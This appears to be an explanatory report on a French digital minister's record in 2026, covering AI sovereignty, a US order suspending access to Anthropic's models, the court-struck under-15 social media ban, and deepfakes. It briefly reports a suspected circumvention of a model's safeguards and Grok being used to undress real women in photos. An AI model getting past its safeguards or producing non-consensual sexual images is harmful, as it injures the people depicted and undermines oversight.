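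Chatelain did not say who would pay for the data centres if foreign investors stayed away. A promising cybersecurity company struggles to raise even €100 million in France. Le Hénanff and Chatelain also disagreed about local benefits. Le Hénanff expected 100,000 jobs around data centres by 2030, up from 48,000 in 2024, and tens of millions of euros for local authorities. Chatelain, whose own area has a new data centre, said that local authorities there reported the opposite. She asked for the evidence, and Latombe invited Le Hénanff to send it.

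### When Washington cut off Anthropic's models

Three weeks after the hearing, one of the dangers Amiel had described became real. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 mostly for organisations it had vetted. The US government then ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, on national security grounds. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company cut off all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. According to DW, Anthropic said it understood that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

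Washington had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, as RTL's *Fin du bras de fer avec la Maison Blanche* (2026) reported. franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) called the consequences of the restrictions limited, but noted the alarm about what the decision meant for the AI race. The models had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them.

Speaking on RTL, a national radio station, on the evening of 15 June, Le Hénanff said the suspension would help Europe "reduce its technological dependencies" (*L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West*, 2026). She also said that Europe had a framework to keep AI under control and cared about both innovation and protection. That framework could not have prevented the suspension, because European law can require a company to make its model safe but cannot make the US government allow the company to supply it. SecNumCloud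 and data centres on French soil would not have helped either. The protection that matters in such a case is another model that works well enough, which is the argument for using Mistral in ministries.

Others saw less opportunity in the episode. The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day* (2026), called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal and said it would be unwise to play it down. Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, wrote that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked the technological results that would free it from decisions made elsewhere.

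Lescure, the full minister, answered for the government in the Assembly. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026) records his view that the American order had backfired because it had deprived American companies of the models too. He promised more investment in sovereign AI and repeated the prime minister's announcement from that morning that the domestic intelligence service would replace software from Palantir, an American data analysis company, with software from ChapsVision, a French one. Four weeks earlier, Chatelain had pressed Le Hénanff on that contract, and she had said that she did not know the file and that her ministry did not intervene in other ministries' choices.

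### The "third way" and the count of results

On 4 November 2026 Le Hénanff told the Senate's economic affairs committee that France should follow a "third way" in AI. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) summarises this as sustainable, inclusive and sovereign AI that does not depend on Chinese or American models. She wanted public purchasing and a European preference to support it. Senators raised the environmental footprint of data centres, the gap between regions and the threat of cyberattacks.

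The phrase has meant several things. In May she credited it to President Macron and used it for the values that technology should be centred on people, transparent, ethical and respectful of the environment. In June Lescure used it for regulation that avoids both the "Wild West" and badly thought-out rules. By November it also meant independence from foreign models, which is much harder to achieve than stating values, but easier to check.

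The sharpest criticism of her results comes from an opinion piece in Contrepoints, a free-market online newspaper. Messéant (2026), in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*, begins with Le Hénanff asking Mistral's chatbot what the government had achieved. The chatbot listed 600 AI ambassadors in 20 regions, 35,000 companies reached through the "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") plan, the observatory, the pact, €655 million from the France 2030 investment plan and €150 billion of announced private investment. Messéant objects that these are plans and committees, and that "Osez l'IA" began before Le Hénanff took office. She contrasts them with about thirty data leaks and cyberattacks in a year, including one at the agency that issues identity documents, which affected more than 12 million people.

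The leaks are a poor measure of Le Hénanff's own work because they hit bodies that other ministers run. Amiel apologised in August for the attack on the tax authority. The complaint about counting activities is stronger. The ambassadors are volunteers who explain AI to companies, associations and public bodies, and their number rose from just over 500 in January to 600 in the October list. "Osez l'IA" is supposed to get companies to adopt AI by 2030, but a count of companies that have heard about it does not show how many now use AI or whether they chose a European product.

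The evidence of change is firmer for the state's own computing, which is mostly Amiel's responsibility. He told the inquiry in May that more than 200,000 public employees had Visio, the state's own video-meeting tool, and that it would be the only one allowed by 2027. The national health insurance fund had decided to move its 80,000 staff to Visio, and the national research centre, the CNRS, had given up Zoom. But 90% of the state's spending on office software as a whole still went to suppliers outside Europe, above all Microsoft.

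## How has she tried to protect children online?

Le Hénanff backed a ban on social networks for under-15s, known as the "digital majority". Parliament passed it in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the French constitution, struck it down in August before it could take effect.

### What France can enforce on its own

Under the DSA, the country where a platform has its EU seat supervises it, which is Ireland for most large platforms. The Commission's role is limited to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Arcom, the French regulator for broadcasting and online platforms, can pass on a complaint about Instagram or X, but it cannot fine either platform under the DSA.

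Le Hénanff therefore needs the Commission to punish platforms, and in both January and May 2026 she cited its €120 million fine on X as a sign that it was willing to do so. The fine is a limited precedent for protecting children, because the Commission imposed it for misleading "verified" badges and for restricting access to advertising and research data, two years after opening its investigation. Several witnesses had told the May inquiry that the Commission was too lenient. Le Hénanff acknowledged their complaint but praised the Commission's "real effort", according to the Assemblée nationale. In the longer term, she wanted rules that make platforms more responsible for how they design their algorithms.

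France can also use its own criminal courts. In January she told deputies that the government had got content removed, had asked for some platforms to be closed and went to court whenever it could. That can work against a particular illegal image or video, but it doesn't help with a legal app that keeps a twelve-year-old scrolling until midnight, which is the problem the digital majority was supposed to address.

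### Her case for a minimum age

On 13 January 2026 Le Hénanff told the economic affairs committee that the government was preparing a bill to keep under-15s off social networks. She said France was working on this with Spain, Cyprus, Denmark, Ireland and other countries, according to the Assemblée nationale. Ireland is a particularly useful ally because many platforms are based there.

She made her full case in the chamber on 26 January, arguing that public authorities have no right to wait when they know of a proven risk to children. In the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du lundi 26 janvier 2026* (2026), she described social networks as traps that companies build to hold children's attention and make money from it. She said the results included anxiety, poor sleep, loss of concentration, cyberbullying and illegal content. She wanted the ban to create "a new social norm", and told young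 people that the law would give them back their freedom.

Le Hénanff said the scientific case no longer needed proving, and cited a new report from Anses, the French health and safety agency. Laure Miller, the deputy behind the bill, told the chamber that Anses had confirmed a link between teenagers' use of social networks and depression, self-harm, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Miller also cited an American study of 6,000 adolescents, in which those who spent one to three hours a day on social networks scored lower in reading, memory and vocabulary.

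These findings are good reasons to worry about social networks, but they are weaker evidence for a ban. A link between use and harm does not show which features cause the harm or whether a legal age limit would reduce it. Australia's experience could not yet settle this either, because its pioneering measure was only a few weeks old, as the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge* notes.

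### How the bill became a general ban

Parliament debated a bill by Miller, a member of President Macron's party, instead of the government bill that Le Hénanff had announced. Miller had filed it on 18 November 2025, after serving as rapporteur of an Assembly inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. The government supported her bill and proposed amendments to rewrite parts of it. Le Hénanff presented the age limit to the chamber, while the education minister, Édouard Geffray, presented the bill's other main measure, a ban on mobile phones in lycées (upper secondary schools).

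Laurent Marcangeli, a deputy from Le Hénanff's own party, had already got a law on the same subject through the Assembly in 2023. Miller said a new attempt was possible only because the European rules had changed in summer 2025. The Commission had published guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which covers the protection of minors, and according to Le Hénanff they explicitly let each country set a minimum age. France had gathered about fifteen member states to press for stronger protection.

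But the DSA also prevents a country from adding its own obligations for platforms. Miller told deputies that she shared their frustration, and that both the Commission and the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, had said the bill could go no further. So the bill put pressure on platforms indirectly, by making it illegal for under-15s to use social networks. A platform that let them in would then face DSA penalties of up to 6% of its turnover. Under the version that the Assembly passed at first reading, the French authorities would have to report suspected breaches by platforms based elsewhere in the EU to the authorities that enforce the DSA.

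The final version of the article was very short. According to the Sénat, it banned under-15s from any social network, as defined in an existing law, but exempted online encyclopaedias, educational or scientific directories, and platforms for free software or open-source educational projects. It did not specify how to check users' ages, so platforms would have had to choose a method themselves.

The Senate had wanted a narrower measure than a blanket ban. According to the Senate, its committee warned that such a ban might be unconstitutional because it restricted children's rights and ignored parents' authority, and noted that the Conseil d'État had raised both concerns. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), dated 8 January, had examined the bill before the Assembly debated it. Le Hénanff nevertheless assured deputies on 26 January that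 the wording was "legally solid".

On 20 July seven deputies and seven senators met to agree on a common text. *Réseaux sociaux* (Mouly, 2026) reported that they chose a ban on all social networks, without the distinctions the Senate had first wanted. Le Hénanff spoke for the government again in the final Assembly debate the next day. The Senate passed the law by 243 votes to 2 and the Assembly by 279 to 81, which made France the first EU country to adopt such a general ban, according to *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans* (Loupia, 2026). Macron wanted it to apply from September.

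### Why the Constitutional Council struck it down

Deputies from the left-wing party La France Insoumise referred the law to the Constitutional Council on 23 July, and the Socialists did the same a day later. In their referral, the Socialists fully supported the law's aims and blamed particular features of the networks, such as endless scrolling and the absence of limits on screen time (PS, 2026). Both groups objected to banning every network regardless of its features or risks.

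The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) begins with the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which protects the free communication of ideas. The Council holds that this freedom now includes access to online services, because people use them to take part in democratic life and express their opinions. Parliament may restrict this freedom only through measures that are necessary, suited to their purpose and proportionate.

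The Council accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limiting their access. It rejected the ban for two reasons connected with its breadth:

- The ban covered any platform where users can connect, communicate, share content and discover other people, whatever its features, its dangers or the protections it offered. The exemptions left out online games with strong social features, sites where people share hobbies or help one another, and networks created for school activities. Some of these services had no established risk to children.
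- The ban covered every child under 15 and gave parents no way to lift it or to allow a particular service. Nobody would have considered the child's age, maturity or family situation.

The Council therefore found the harm to freedom of expression disproportionate. It also objected on privacy grounds, because a platform can only keep out under-15s by asking everyone, including adults, for proof of age, and parliament had set no conditions or limits for those checks.

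The decision went against choices Le Hénanff had defended. In January she had said the ban should follow the broad European definition of a social network, because children would otherwise move to other services with the same risks. She had also said the ban would not affect services designed for children or private messaging, but the final list of exemptions included neither. In May she told the inquiry that 54% of people under 25 got their news mainly from social networks, video platforms or AI tools, which helps explain the Council's starting point. Most of them are older than 15, but the figure shows how much a person can lose without access to these services.

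The point about parents is harder to settle. Miller had argued that it was unfair to make families contend alone with systems built to defeat a child's willpower, and that some teenagers would welcome an official excuse to stay offline. If parents can grant exceptions, children whose parents refuse are again left out, and the "new social norm" weakens. Parliament can still pursue an age limit, but the Council required it to take some account of the particular child and service.

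The Council had examined only the first article, so the rest of the law was unaffected. Macron promulgated it on 24 August, including the phone ban in lycées and measures to teach pupils and parents about screens, according to *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) by IREDIC, a French institute of media law.

### The second attempt

RTL's *Un revers politique pour Emmanuel Macron* (2026) treated the ruling as a setback for the president, who had made the ban a main measure of his term. Carbonnet's *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans* (2026) reported that Macron submitted a new version on 14 September, exactly a month after the ruling. The government sent it to Brussels. Leduc's *Écrans des adolescents* (2026) says the new version focuses on removing addictive features for young users instead of blocking whole platforms.

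This is closer to what the Socialists had asked for, and to Le Hénanff's position in May, when she spoke of protecting children from the networks' "features" as well as their business model. It also answers part of the Council's first objection, since a rule about endless scrolling would not affect a school network that doesn't use it. The privacy problem remains, because a platform that must switch off a feature for under-15s still has to find out which users are under 15.

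The pseudonymous blog post *Nouvelle claque pour le législateur sur le numérique* (Authueil, 2026) argues that France is caught between two sets of rules. The Constitutional Council wants French law to set safeguards for age checks, while the Commission said in its July opinion on the bill that national laws cannot dictate how platforms check age. Le Hénanff had told deputies that the ban was fully compatible with EU law. The guidelines gave her grounds for saying so about the minimum age, but the dispute over age checks is a separate issue. France might still be able to limit what happens to people's data without prescribing a method for checking age, though the two are hard to separate. An EU-wide rule would avoid the problem.

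The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said in September that France had lost time by not starting from the Senate's text. The Senate had adopted her bill at the end of 2025, but the government had not taken it up. Her complaint is fair for the first months of the debate, but she was also one of the two rapporteurs who presented the July compromise (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*, title page).

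By early December 2026 the under-15 ban was still not law, and the government was trying to revive it. The Senate's European affairs committee had adopted a draft resolution by Morin-Desailly and Pierre Ouzoulias in favour of a gradual European approach. *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) reports that they want platforms to build protection into their services from the design stage, so that children's safety does not depend on a single age threshold. The resolution would not bind the government, but it shows that Le Hénanff cannot count on the Senate to vote for another general ban as it did in July.

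### Workarounds and the charge that the ban is too slight

Critics also doubted that a ban would work. Louis Boyard, a deputy from La France Insoumise, called the law unenforceable. Miller conceded that some under-15s would get around the checks, but thought a clear limit would still make parents more watchful. Geffray defended the phone ban on similar grounds, saying there would be no highway code if rules were worthwhile only when the state could check everyone. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many children would have to comply for the benefit to justify checking every adult's age. Neither Miller nor Le Hénanff mentioned in their opening speeches that adults would have to prove their age.

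More broadly, Boyard accused the government of blaming phones for problems it had made worse. He cited student poverty, pressure from the university admissions system and cuts to school psychologists' posts. Le Hénanff had acknowledged in her speech that an age limit would not remove every risk and the government would need to do more in health, education, prevention, culture and support for parents.

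The Ecologist deputy Lisa Belluco had already called the age limit "a bit slight" at the hearing on 13 January. She was worried about screens in general, including the software that schools use, and cited a Radio France investigation which alleged that the president's office had blocked a ready-made plan involving several ministries. Le Hénanff replied that the digital majority was "a first step". She said she was drawing on a 2024 report on children and screens, which made about thirty proposals, and on a report on influencers and social networks, which made 78 and had reached the prime minister the day before. She wanted to combine all this work in one large bill. She did not say whether the government would carry out the plan Belluco had asked about.

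### Pornographic sites and AI-made sexual images

At the same hearing, Louise Morel, a centrist deputy, asked which pornographic sites had already been punished for letting children in. The SREN law allows the authorities to block such sites, and the decree needed to apply this part of the law had been published. Morel said two million children were exposed to pornographic sites every month. Le Hénanff's reply did not mention pornographic sites.

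Morel spoke mainly about Grok, the AI system built into X. Some users were asking it to alter photos of real women to undress them or put them in bikinis. Morel quoted Sarah El Haïry, the government's commissioner for children, who had said that the image may be artificial but the harm is real. X had nearly fifteen million users in France and by default collected their public photos to train the system. Morel asked how the government would make sure people consented to this, and what penalties would deter the companies.

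Le Hénanff called the affair "unacceptable". She said the government went to court after every such incident to get the images removed and the offenders punished. She also said the criminal code already provided for three years in prison and a €75,000 fine for sexual deepfakes. "There is no impunity," she told Morel. She did not address consent to the use of photos for training. Cyrielle Chatelain later asked why the minister was still on X, and Le Hénanff replied that she had an account but did not use its generative AI.

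Criminal law gives victims a real remedy, but it is slow. The image already exists by the time anyone complains, and the police have to identify whoever made or shared it. Preventing more images requires acting on the AI tool that makes them. Le Hénanff seemed to accept that the law needed strengthening, since she had opened the hearing by asking for stronger powers against abuses of generative AI.

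The "nudification" ban that France sought in the AI omnibus applies to the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited apps that use AI to undress people in photos and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.
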